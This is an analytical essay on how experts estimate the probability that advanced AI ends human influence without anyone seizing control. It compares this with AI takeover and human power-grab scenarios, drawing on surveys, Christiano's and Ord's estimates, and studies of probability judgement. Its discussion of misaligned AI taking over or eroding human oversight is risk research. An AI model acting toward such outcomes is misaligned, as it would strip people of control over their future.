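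Forecasters can underestimate the risk if they assess each safeguard separately without checking whether they share a weakness. Suppose that the economy, the state and culture could each protect human influence, and that each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they all fail for the same reason, because institutions no longer need people, the chance is 30%, about 11 times as high.

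Relying on several safeguards isn't always a mistake. Davidson may be wrong, but he gave separate reasons why people would keep influence in the economy and in culture, so he wasn't passing the problem on. Kulveit's point is about how closely the failures are linked, and it would be just as strong if nobody had ever tried to avoid the problem.

Kulveit's "flinch" is a psychological claim that people follow the argument for a while and then drift towards a more familiar danger or a technical detail, such as whether machines will ever give better massages than humans. Some alignment researchers tell him aligned AI will solve the problem later. He also thinks careers and funding in AI safety favour established problems, and that researchers at AI companies have little to gain from questioning where the whole project leads.

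One alignment researcher's reply partly supported this. He found the argument important and didn't know how to refute it, but he had many ideas for technical work and none for preventing disempowerment. He admitted that this tempted him to dismiss the argument. He also thought he was right to continue his own work, which was going well. A person can neglect a problem because he has something more useful to do, even if neglecting it makes him a bit uneasy.

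Other readers offered simpler explanations. One stopped after the summary because he expected faster progress and more concentrated power, and so found the scenario unlikely. Another said big theories about AI are common and usually bad, so people won't spend hours on each one. He had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still didn't find it easy, although he knew the authors. Kulveit answered that the introduction takes no more than ten minutes to read. A third thought the threat was vaguer than other threats, with fewer obvious projects to work on, and asked for detailed examples of how it would happen. A fourth said even people who agree with a new idea rarely have time to work on it.

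Kulveit presents his post as a subjective account and ends by saying he doesn't really know what is going on. He didn't count how many people reacted in each way or compare their reactions to an equally unfamiliar argument about something else. His co-authors had noticed some of the same patterns, but they were defending the same paper. People with good reasons for rejecting an argument can easily seem evasive to someone convinced of it. The post is useful evidence that these conversations happened, and it suggests hypotheses about why people reacted as they did, but it is weak evidence that avoidance explains the missing numbers.

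The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the first two versions of AI Impacts' combined question date from 2022, more than two years before Kulveit and his colleagues published their paper, so the organisers could not have been avoiding that paper. They could have been avoiding Christiano's or Critch's earlier accounts, but their preference for questions with clear answers would have led them to the same questions.

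An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. An organiser could randomly assign half of a group to answer questions about AI takeover and the other half to answer questions about an uncontrolled outcome, using descriptions of the same length and equally clear criteria. If many more people in the second half refused to answer or wrote about a different risk, Kulveit's explanation would become more plausible. If both halves answered equally readily, the simplest explanation would be that nobody had asked them before.

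## What surveys of experts have found

In two surveys, experts came close to estimating the probability of a catastrophe that leaves no one in control. In 2020, AI safety researchers divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios, including Christiano's "whimper" scenario. In late 2025, a larger and more varied group estimated how much harm 24 AI risks would do by 2030. The risks included competition and the loss of human agency, but nobody asked them who would end up in control.

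### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at organisations that work on AI safety or governance. Seventy-five (56%) replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred. A sixth entry, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

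Two of the scenarios were AI takeovers. In "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the other, from the second part of Christiano's essay, training accidentally produces several AI systems that seek influence, and people either die out or permanently lose all their influence. In another scenario, AI makes a war between humans catastrophic, and in another, somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

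The remaining scenario, from the first part of Christiano's essay, is the closest to an uncontrolled outcome. In it, AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals instead of the ones people care about, "causing us to permanently lose some influence over the future". The definition excludes futures in which either of the two takeover scenarios also occurs. On average, respondents gave this scenario 18%.

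The word "some" makes the requirement weaker than in the second takeover scenario, where people must lose all their influence or die. Respondents could count a future in which people permanently lose a little of their influence but keep most of it. They were supposed to assume that an existential catastrophe had happened, which rules out trivial losses, but they still had to decide how large a loss would qualify.

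Of the 100 invented catastrophes described earlier, the survey's definition covers the 20 in which nobody seizes power and excludes the 20 in which erosion ends in an AI takeover. It doesn't address the 15 in which erosion ends in a human power grab, so a respondent could count those as misuse, lost influence, or both. Someone who knew all 100 futures in detail could therefore put the probability of lost influence at either 20% or 35%.

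In another respect, the scenario is too narrow, because it covers only AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for what people want. A respondent who shared Duvenaud's worry about aligned AI would have had to put it under "other scenarios".

When Carlier, Clarke and Schuett summarised their results, they grouped the lost-influence scenario with the two takeover scenarios, as cases in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future. They reported that the median respondent gave the three together 50%. That figure is not the share for AI takeover alone, because it includes a scenario in which nobody has to seize control.

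### Medians, means and disagreement

The survey's averages were similar for all five named scenarios.

| Entry | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |

The six entries are supposed to cover every possibility, but their medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. Medians can add up to less than 100% even when each person's answers add up to 100%. Here are three hypothetical researchers who disagree strongly about what the catastrophe would be.

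| | Takeover | War | Lost influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The median doesn't depend on how far the highest answer is from the others, so it leaves out most of what each researcher believes. The same effect appears in the survey's actual results, where the medians for lost influence and the two takeover scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, but the median estimate for the three together was 50%.

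If each respondent's answers add up to 100%, the means do too. In this survey the means seem to add up to slightly more, at least 105%. They were 16% for each of the two takeover scenarios, 18% for lost influence, at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for other scenarios. Rounding can explain up to 3 points of the excess. Some respondents may also have skipped an entry or counted the same future twice, which the definitions allowed.

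A mean is sensitive to extreme answers, and every entry had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. With 75 respondents, one person changing their answer from 10% to 70% raises the mean by 0.8 percentage points. A few high answers could therefore account for much of the gap between an entry's median and its mean.

Most individual researchers did not consider the scenarios about equally likely, even though the averages were similar. Of the respondents, 64% gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and about half gave at least two of them 5% or less. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and another quarter were at or above 20%.

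Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also measured disagreement by the average distance between the answers and their mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the entry. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different entry, the distance would have been about 28 points. The respondents disagreed widely, though most of them still spread their probability over several scenarios.

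The survey's respondents weren't very sure of their own answers. They rated their confidence from 0, for a random answer, to 6, for being as certain as one can be about the odds of a fair die, and the median rating was 2.

"Other scenarios" had the highest median of any entry, although people tend to put too little probability on a leftover entry like this. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. At least a few were variations on the three that involve misaligned AI, and some may have been uncontrolled outcomes of the kind Duvenaud describes. The results don't show how many, so part of the 25% for "other scenarios" can't be reliably moved to the 18% for lost influence.

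### From a share to a probability

Because the survey's answers are conditional on an AI catastrophe, they are shares of a forecaster's p(doom). If her total is 10% and she gives lost influence a 15% share of it, her probability for that scenario is

0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, or 1.5%

With a p(doom) of 10%, the survey's mean share of 18% would give a probability of 1.8%, and a share in the range of the medians would give between 1% and 1.25%. Differences in p(doom) matter much more. With a 15% share, a forecaster whose p(doom) is 50% would get 7.5%, and one whose p(doom) is 1% would get 0.15%.

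Doing the same calculation for a whole group, with an average p(doom) from one survey and an average share from another, can give a badly wrong result if people with high totals tend to give different shares from people with low ones. In the first example below, one researcher has a total of 18% and a share of 5%, while another has a total of 2% and a share of 25%. The second example swaps their shares.

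| | Average total | Average share | Product of the averages | Average of their own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The high total goes with the low share | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| The high total goes with the high share | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The averages are identical in both examples, but the researchers' real average is more than three times as high in the second. The published results of the 2020 survey don't pair any respondent's shares with a total, so even if the group's average p(doom) were known to be 10%, nobody could tell whether 1.5% was too high or too low.

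The survey is also six years old. The researchers answered it before ChatGPT existed, before Critch published the Production Web, and more than four years before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Opinions were already changing, with 69% of respondents saying they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, perhaps because they had come to think that something else would probably happen first.

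Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wrote that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and asked readers to treat it as one piece of evidence among many. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. AI Impacts has since surveyed far more researchers, but asked about extinction and disempowerment together. The 18% is best read as what a small community thought in 2020, and may be a poor guide to what they think now.

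### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on a much more recent survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw how the others had answered and their anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. To qualify, experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance.

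Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They distributed 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and again assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

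Five of the 24 risks relate to uncontrolled outcomes. The table shows the average probability that each would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, with 95% confidence intervals where the study's text gives them.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | About 14% | 5–10% |
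| Loss of human agency | 127 | Above 5% | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | Above 5% | 5–10% |

Some of these entries are bounds inferred from the study's general findings. With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and only five stayed above 10%. The last three entries were not among those five, so they fall between 5% and 10%. The figure of about 14% comes from the 14–17% range that the study gives for governance failure and competitive dynamics together.

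The confidence intervals for power centralisation and competitive dynamics overlap almost completely, so their order means little. With mitigations, the probability for competitive dynamics fell by almost 10 percentage points, while the probability for power centralisation fell by only 7. The researchers point out that high ratings have more room to fall, but that can't explain this difference, because power centralisation started slightly higher.

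The panelists' comments suggest why they were more hopeful about competition. One thought that AI developers could form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to set minimum standards and police one another, but was less certain that countries could do something similar. Another called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits.

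This gives only mild support to Davidson's view that rivals can cooperate when competition threatens all of them, because the study left the mitigations almost entirely undefined. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing system, so they may have been estimating the effects of different mitigations.

The experts' figures may also be too high in general. Some of the experts had volunteered for the study, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey. People especially worried about AI may have been more willing to complete it. The panelists were also specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

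### Causes and outcomes

The study's 16.6% for competitive dynamics is not a probability of competitive drift, because competitive dynamics are a cause that could lead to several outcomes. The definition given to the panelists describes AI developers or countries that race to build and use AI, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The 16.6% could include cases where an unsafe system seizes power, which would be an AI takeover, and cases where a company that wins the race helps a small group seize power. It could also include cases where a faulty system cuts off the electricity in several countries for a month, after which people repair the damage and carry on.

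The panelists' comments show how differently they understood the risk. One described catastrophes caused by cutting corners on safety or by rushing to build AI that improves itself. Another described chatbots that tell vulnerable users whatever keeps them talking. Neither described a scenario like Critch's Production Web.

Power centralisation is even further from an uncontrolled outcome. The definition covers power and resources that accumulate to particular groups, especially those that own powerful AI. If these groups actually direct what their AI does, somebody is in control. The 18% therefore includes the oligarchies that Davidson expects, and a forecaster who added it to her estimate for uncontrolled outcomes would be including many futures that somebody controls.

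Gradual disempowerment was not among the 24 risks on the list, which the researchers took from a repository that sorts 1,725 documented risks into categories. Parts of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues fit at least six of the 24. Job losses come under inequality and unemployment, AI-made culture under the devaluation of human effort, and confusion about what is true under the loss of a shared reality. Other parts fit governance failure, power centralisation and loss of human agency. The researchers cite the argument as a possible reason some risks persist despite mitigations, but they did not ask the panelists to rate the process as a whole.

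The definition of loss of human agency, which sounds like the nearest match, mentions people who delegate key decisions to AI but is largely about individuals who feel disempowered, think less well, or can no longer shape a fulfilling life. One panelist, explaining a 10% chance of severe harm, wrote about people who depend on AI for emotional support. Another gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual and 5% with mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment and the danger that a society's values become permanently fixed. Among the comments that the study reproduces, these figures are the closest to an estimate for gradual disempowerment, but they are one anonymous person's opinion and cover every catastrophe that person expected from a loss of agency by 2030.

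The panelists also chose the three risks that worried them most, and one panelist's reason for choosing loss of human agency matches fragmented loss of control almost exactly. This panelist expected millions of AI agents to interact in ways that nobody had foreseen or intended. People would lose track of the whole system but depend on it too heavily to switch it off and find out what was wrong.

The same panelist suspected that people might have only five years to act on any chance of avoiding the worst outcomes. Someone who expects the point of no return in 2029 but the complete loss of human influence only in 2060 should give a low probability to a catastrophe before 2030, and would therefore seem unworried in a study limited to the next five years.

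### Why the figures can't be added

Each expert considered the risks one at a time, so the same disaster could be counted several times. In a hypothetical case, two companies race to release a model, the regulator lacks the staff to test it, and a terrorist group uses it to make a weapon that kills two million people. An expert could reasonably count this under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The figures for power centralisation, competitive dynamics and governance failure add up to about 49%, but the total has no useful meaning because the categories overlap.

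The panelists didn't follow a single rule for whether a risk's probability should include the harm it causes through other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm because it directly causes other harms, such as the spread of autonomous weapons. Another gave AI systems that nobody understands only a low chance of doing harm, because they thought that harm belonged mostly under the risks that follow. A third described multi-agent risks as mainly a catalyst for other risks. An expert who traces disasters back to their causes will give competition a much higher figure than one who counts each disaster under the harm it ends in, even if both expect the same disasters.

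The overlap also limits what we can conclude from the finding that 18 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there were 18 independent risks of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

If a single event would trigger all 18 and nothing else would trigger any of them, the combined probability would be 10%. The researchers didn't ask for this probability, and they warn against inferring from the separate figures that it is high.

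### What counted as catastrophic

One panelist pointed out that ordinary economic change could easily cause $100 billion in losses, one of the two catastrophic thresholds mentioned earlier. If a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year were each out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion, and this could happen even if almost everyone, including most of those engineers, eventually became better off.

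Harm could also count as catastrophic without deaths or financial losses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results to a general audience, mentions "civilization-scale intangible harms" such as the collapse of democratic norms. The full scale included authoritarian rule that nobody can remove and a worldwide collapse of democracy. A panelist could have counted a permanent loss of human influence as catastrophic even if everybody stayed alive and rich. But that outcome would be in the same category as a million people out of work for a year, and the published average doesn't separate the two.

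The researchers admit that the different kinds of harm may not match in severity. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also had a gap between severe financial losses, which stopped at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which began at $100 billion. Comments about cyberattacks and fraud give $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, so at least one panelist seems to have used the wrong threshold.

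*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that its severity levels may be easier to picture for some risks, such as those to security, than for gradual social and economic changes, and that this could have systematically affected the ratings. The caution applies directly to uncontrolled outcomes.

The ratings for overreliance on AI fit this explanation. Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts chose their three greatest concerns. One panelist who chose it described a silent erosion of judgement that reinforces itself and becomes very hard to reverse, which the severity scale can't record well. But the rankings may also differ because only the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while all the experts could name it as a concern, and those who knew less about it may have worried more.

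## What ends up in the leftover category

The 2020 survey of safety researchers included a residual category, "other scenarios", for whatever its named scenarios left out, and the median for it was 20%. Individual forecasters use residual categories too, and a catastrophe that leaves no one in control is often counted in one, together with other scenarios.

### Christiano's 46%

In April 2023, four years after he described the "whimper", Paul Christiano published several estimates of how likely AI is to turn out very badly, after some people misinterpreted numbers he had quoted on a podcast. His broadest estimate, which has three parts, was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, by one of his readers, reproduces the figures.

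| Part | Probability | Share of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 47.8% |
| Additional extinction | 9% | 19.6% |
| Messing it up in some other way | 15% | 32.6% |

The 22% combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over with a 7% chance that a takeover happens only later, after those systems have built smarter ones. The 9% covers disasters such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The last entry is the leftover category, which makes up about a third of the total.

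AI takeover accounts for less than half of Christiano's total, though it is the risk he is best known for studying. One reader had thought his total was closer to 20% than to 50%, perhaps after hearing only the takeover figure.

The leftover category makes up an even larger share of the bad futures that most people survive. Christiano gives a 20% chance that most humans die within the ten years, 11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons. Most people are still alive at the end of the decade in the other 26 of the 46 percentage points, and 15 of those 26 are in the leftover category.

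He put very different amounts of work into the two 15% figures. He said that only the one for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and that he had thought about the other questions in passing. That makes the leftover one of the least considered numbers in the list. He didn't recommend deferring to the takeover figure, and still less to the others. He also said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

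### What the 15% could contain

Christiano's examples of "some other way" are driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. Each could describe more than one kind of catastrophe.

People might drive themselves crazy in the way Kulveit fears, as AI-made culture gradually changes what they believe and want. Nobody would have to intend this, so it could happen with no one in control. But a government might use AI persuasion to make its citizens give up their power, which would be a human power grab. A permanent dystopia might have a dictator in charge, or it might be a bureaucracy that its own officials can't change.

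Unwise commitments are harder to classify. A legitimate government might put AI systems in charge of enforcing a treaty and prevent later governments from amending it. If this ended human influence over the future, it would be an uncontrolled outcome, since nobody set out to take power. If the government instead promised away most of the resources humanity could ever use, people might still run their own affairs.

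Suppose each of the three examples gets a third of the 15%. If all the dystopias are dictatorships and the other two examples leave no one in control, then outcomes with no one in control get 10%. If the dystopias are still dictatorships, but people go crazy because governments manipulate them and the unwise commitments leave people in charge, those outcomes get 0%. Christiano's figures are compatible with both readings, and he didn't say that the three examples were equally likely or that there were no others.

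One reader took Christiano to mean that "going crazy" was roughly as large a risk as AI takeover, and suggested that preventing it might be a neglected opportunity. But "going crazy" is only one of the examples that Christiano's 15% covers. Another reader replied that "going crazy" would probably be harder to influence than a takeover, because it would happen later, when people had a great deal of superhuman AI labour to help them.

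Christiano may have counted some uncontrolled outcomes outside the leftover category. He defines an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and we have failed to make them share our values or care much about helping us. He adds that humanity would have given up control of its destiny, which can happen without anyone seizing it. His 22% for takeover might therefore include a world in which millions of AI systems make every decision and none of them can steer the whole. Critch's Production Web, in which people eventually run out of oxygen, could also belong there, or in the 9% for additional extinction. So even a complete breakdown of the leftover 15% wouldn't give his probability for an uncontrolled outcome.

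*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* includes a diagram by Michael Trazzi showing probability flowing from one event to the next. The post describes the diagram as very easy to read but notes that the specific flows were probably guesses. Christiano doesn't appear to have published a revised breakdown since 2023. A reader still used the 2023 figures for Christiano's views in a later argument about someone else's p(doom).

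### Dystopias that might end

A different reader objected that some futures are neither good nor irreversibly bad, such as a dictatorship in which AI keeps one immortal person in power. Whether humanity could recover would depend on that person's psychology. There is some evidence that people become slightly more agreeable as they age, and this might continue for thousands of years. The dictator's character might also improve from reading the classics over ten thousand years.

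The reader compared this to a gamble with a 10% chance of utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years of tyranny, after which humanity gambles again. The chance of losing at least ten times in a row, and so spending at least 10,000 years under tyrants, is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35%

On average, utopia would arrive after 9,000 years, and the chance that it never arrives is zero. A forecaster who counts only permanent losses would give this gamble a 0% chance of existential catastrophe, while one who counts any loss of influence that lasts a century, as in the rule discussed earlier, would give it 90%.

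This objection applies more to dictatorships than to uncontrolled outcomes, because a dictator who has a change of heart can put things right, and nobody can do that alone when no one is in control. Suppose Christiano's 15% consists of 9 points of dictatorship and 6 points of uncontrolled outcomes. If a forecaster decides that two-thirds of the dictatorships would eventually end well, the leftover falls from 15 points to 9, and the uncontrolled share rises from 40% to 67%.

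### A leftover outside the total

Christiano includes his leftover category in his probability of disaster. One person who replied to him instead set aside a 33% chance that the outcome won't fit any of their categories. They called this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that people can't reliably express as a probability.

For the remaining 67%, the reply gives a 10% chance that people misuse AI catastrophically, for example to make weapons. If they don't, it gives a 40% chance that AI takes over the world before researchers solve alignment and a 60% chance that they solve it first.

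| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | 0.67 × 0.1 | 7% |
| AI takeover | 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 | 24% |
| Things go fine | 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 36% |
| None of the above | | 33% |

This forecaster's p(doom) is 31%, the sum of their probabilities for misuse and takeover. They put another 33% on unclassified futures, so the total would rise to 64% if all of those ended in disaster. They were more sceptical than Christiano about catastrophes without a takeover, because they thought the world was robust and that derailing it would take active effort. They probably wouldn't give catastrophes that leave no one in control much of the 33%. But such a catastrophe would most naturally belong in that category, and anyone who quoted only the 31% would leave it out.

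### Ord's table

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord considers all existential dangers, from asteroids to AI, and estimates the chance that each of several causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. These are the largest entries in his table, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces. "Anthropogenic" means caused by people.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
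| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |

Ord has two leftover categories, "unforeseen" and "other". Together they total 5.3 percentage points, more than half his figure for unaligned AI and about 28% of the sum of all his entries. Christiano gives his leftover category a similar share, although he and Ord were dividing up different things.

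Ord's book describes something very like an uncontrolled outcome, an "undesired dystopia" in which people don't want the world they live in but can't coordinate to change it. He also describes permanent dystopias that a small group forces on everybody else and ones that most people want. His table has no entry for any of the three. Presumably they belong under "other anthropogenic risks" rather than "unforeseen" ones, since he had already described them. If so, an undesired dystopia can have at most 2%, and that figure also covers the other kinds of dystopia and dangers unrelated to AI. If AI systems with the wrong goals helped to bring it about, some of its probability might instead be in the 10% for unaligned AI.

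*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reports that Ord warned readers not to take his numbers as completely objective or precise, because he meant them to show the right order of magnitude. Nobody can usefully divide a 2% estimate that rough into smaller parts. *Some thoughts* adds that people might anchor on his estimates, starting from his numbers and not moving far enough away. They could also anchor on his list of dangers, and a forecaster who copies its headings will have nowhere to put an undesired dystopia except under "other".

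Unforeseen risks and "other" risks call for different treatment. Nobody can list the unforeseen risks, so a forecaster can only guess at their total. Somebody could name the "other" risks, and psychologists have studied how naming them affects people's estimates.

### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the ways something can go wrong. Its main branches are general kinds of failure, which may divide into more specific ones. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people react when branches are missing from a tree for a car that fails to start.

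In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe how they asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each cause. One group saw a full tree of causes, with six named branches and a branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees that kept "all other problems" but only three of the named branches. The researchers told every group in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

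The students' average answers are below, as percentages. A dash means that the researchers had removed the branch.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Short tree A (29 students) | Short tree B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
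| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't make the fault rarer, so the missing branches' entire share should have moved to "other". In short tree A, those branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only 6.2, about 16% of what it should have gained. The students gave nearly all the rest to the batteries, fuel systems and engines still shown. In short tree B, "other" gained about 28% of what it should have.

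The researchers then gave the full tree to 13 professional mechanics and short tree A to another 16. The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but those who saw the short tree put "other" at 21.5%, less than half of the 44.1% it should have been. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics added 41% of the missing amount to "other", while students who saw the same tree added only 16%. With so few mechanics, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, they made a large underestimate in a field they knew well, and no one has comparable experience with civilisations losing control of their future.

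In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower the estimate for the whole problem as well as for the leftover category.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people give the leftover category so little probability. Availability means people forget causes they aren't reminded of. Ambiguity means they are unsure what each heading covers, so someone might put a faulty starter motor under "battery". Credibility means they trust the tree to include everything important.

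It matters which explanation applies to AI forecasts. A researcher who forgets about gradual disempowerment leaves it out of her estimate. One who thinks it comes under "AI takeover" has already counted it, and would count it twice if asked to raise his probability for the leftover category. A third may assume that the organisers would have listed it if it were likely, in which case their choice of categories strongly influences the answer.

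### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results. They suggest that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. If H is one possibility and A is the alternative, then

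judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Unpacking a description means naming some of its parts, and this usually increases its support. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" seems likelier than "death from a natural cause", although they are the same event.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that an AI catastrophe happens and gives support of 4 to an AI takeover, 3 to a human power grab and 3 to "something else", so her probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. She is then asked to split "something else" into an uncontrolled outcome and everything that still remains, and she gives these support of 2 and 2.5. The total support is now 11.5. Although she has learned nothing new about AI, the two parts of the old leftover category together rise from 30% to 39% (4.5/11.5), and AI takeover falls from 40% to 35%.

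In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the same pattern among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that she had only one condition and that their answers had to add up to 100%.

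On the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" 50%. On the longer one, they gave the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although these covered exactly the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors surely already knew about appendicitis, but it seemed more likely to them once it was listed.

In another experiment, 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of only one outcome for a man in hospital with a heart attack.

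| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these must happen, but the estimates add up to 164%. When there were only two possibilities, the estimates added up to about 100%. In that case, 149 medical students in Toronto each judged either the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, and the averages were 78% and 21%.

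An organiser who asked different groups about AI takeovers, human power grabs and uncontrolled outcomes might have the same problem. Each group would focus on its own catastrophe, and the three estimates could easily add up to more than the p(doom) given by a fourth group asked only for the total.

When asked about a possibility, people might reasonably take the question as a hint that the possibility is serious. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because it also appeared when people knew that chance had decided which possibility they would judge. In one such test, each person estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of his or her own telephone number. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

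The wording of a list can affect decisions too. Another group of Toronto students read about a woman with a fever and headache. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. A list could sway people who fund research on AI risk in the same way.

### Giving it a line of its own

These experiments are a reason to think that leftover probabilities in AI forecasts are too low, but the effect depends on how the forecaster reaches a total. Respondents to the 2020 survey divided up a fixed 100%, so any probability they should have given to "other scenarios" went to takeover, war or another named entry. Christiano's total is the sum of its parts, so if he should have given "some other way" 20% instead of 15%, his takeover figure would stay at 22% and his total would rise from 46% to 51%. He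 may also have underestimated his leftover less than most people do, since he named three examples, which partly unpacks it.

It would be a mistake to correct these forecasts with the ratios from the car experiment, because it compared people's answers with each other and not with counts of real breakdowns. To match the answers of people who saw the full tree, the mechanics' "other" would have had to be about twice as high and the students' about three times as high. This shows that the answers were inconsistent, but the people who saw the full tree might have been further from the truth.

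The heart-attack experiment is a better check because doctors have records of how long such patients live. The average estimate for each of the four outcomes was higher than the frequency in the medical literature. A person who concentrates on one named possibility can therefore give it too high a probability, and this could happen with a catastrophe that leaves no one in control once it is listed separately.

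Splitting the leftover category into separate items could raise its estimated probability. In *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when it was split in two, while adding detail to a branch had only a small effect. A survey that listed gradual disempowerment, competitive drift and fragmented loss of control separately, next to a single item for AI takeover, would probably inflate estimates for outcomes that leave no one in control. The 2020 survey may have had the opposite bias, because it listed two kinds of AI takeover and only one way of losing influence without a takeover.

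Redelmeier and colleagues know of no simple method that removes the effect. They advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities that are about equally specific. For AI, this would mean dividing a takeover, a coup and an uncontrolled outcome into about the same number of parts.

An organiser could also measure how much the list matters by using two versions, as the Stanford experiment did. Suppose that respondents with a short list give "other" 20%, while those whose list also names an uncontrolled outcome give that outcome 18% and "other" 12%. Naming the outcome has raised the total for the same set of futures from 20% to 30%. If the remaining 12% is about right, the first group implicitly gave uncontrolled outcomes only 8%, less than half the second group's 18%. If only the 18% were published, readers couldn't tell how much of it came from the list.

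## Numbers given by individual researchers

Very few people have published a probability for humanity losing its influence without a takeover or a coup. Andrew Critch, who wrote the Production Web story, has come closest. Other researchers have given a combined probability for several kinds of catastrophe, or have compared two kinds without giving a probability for either.

### A separate figure for gradual extinction

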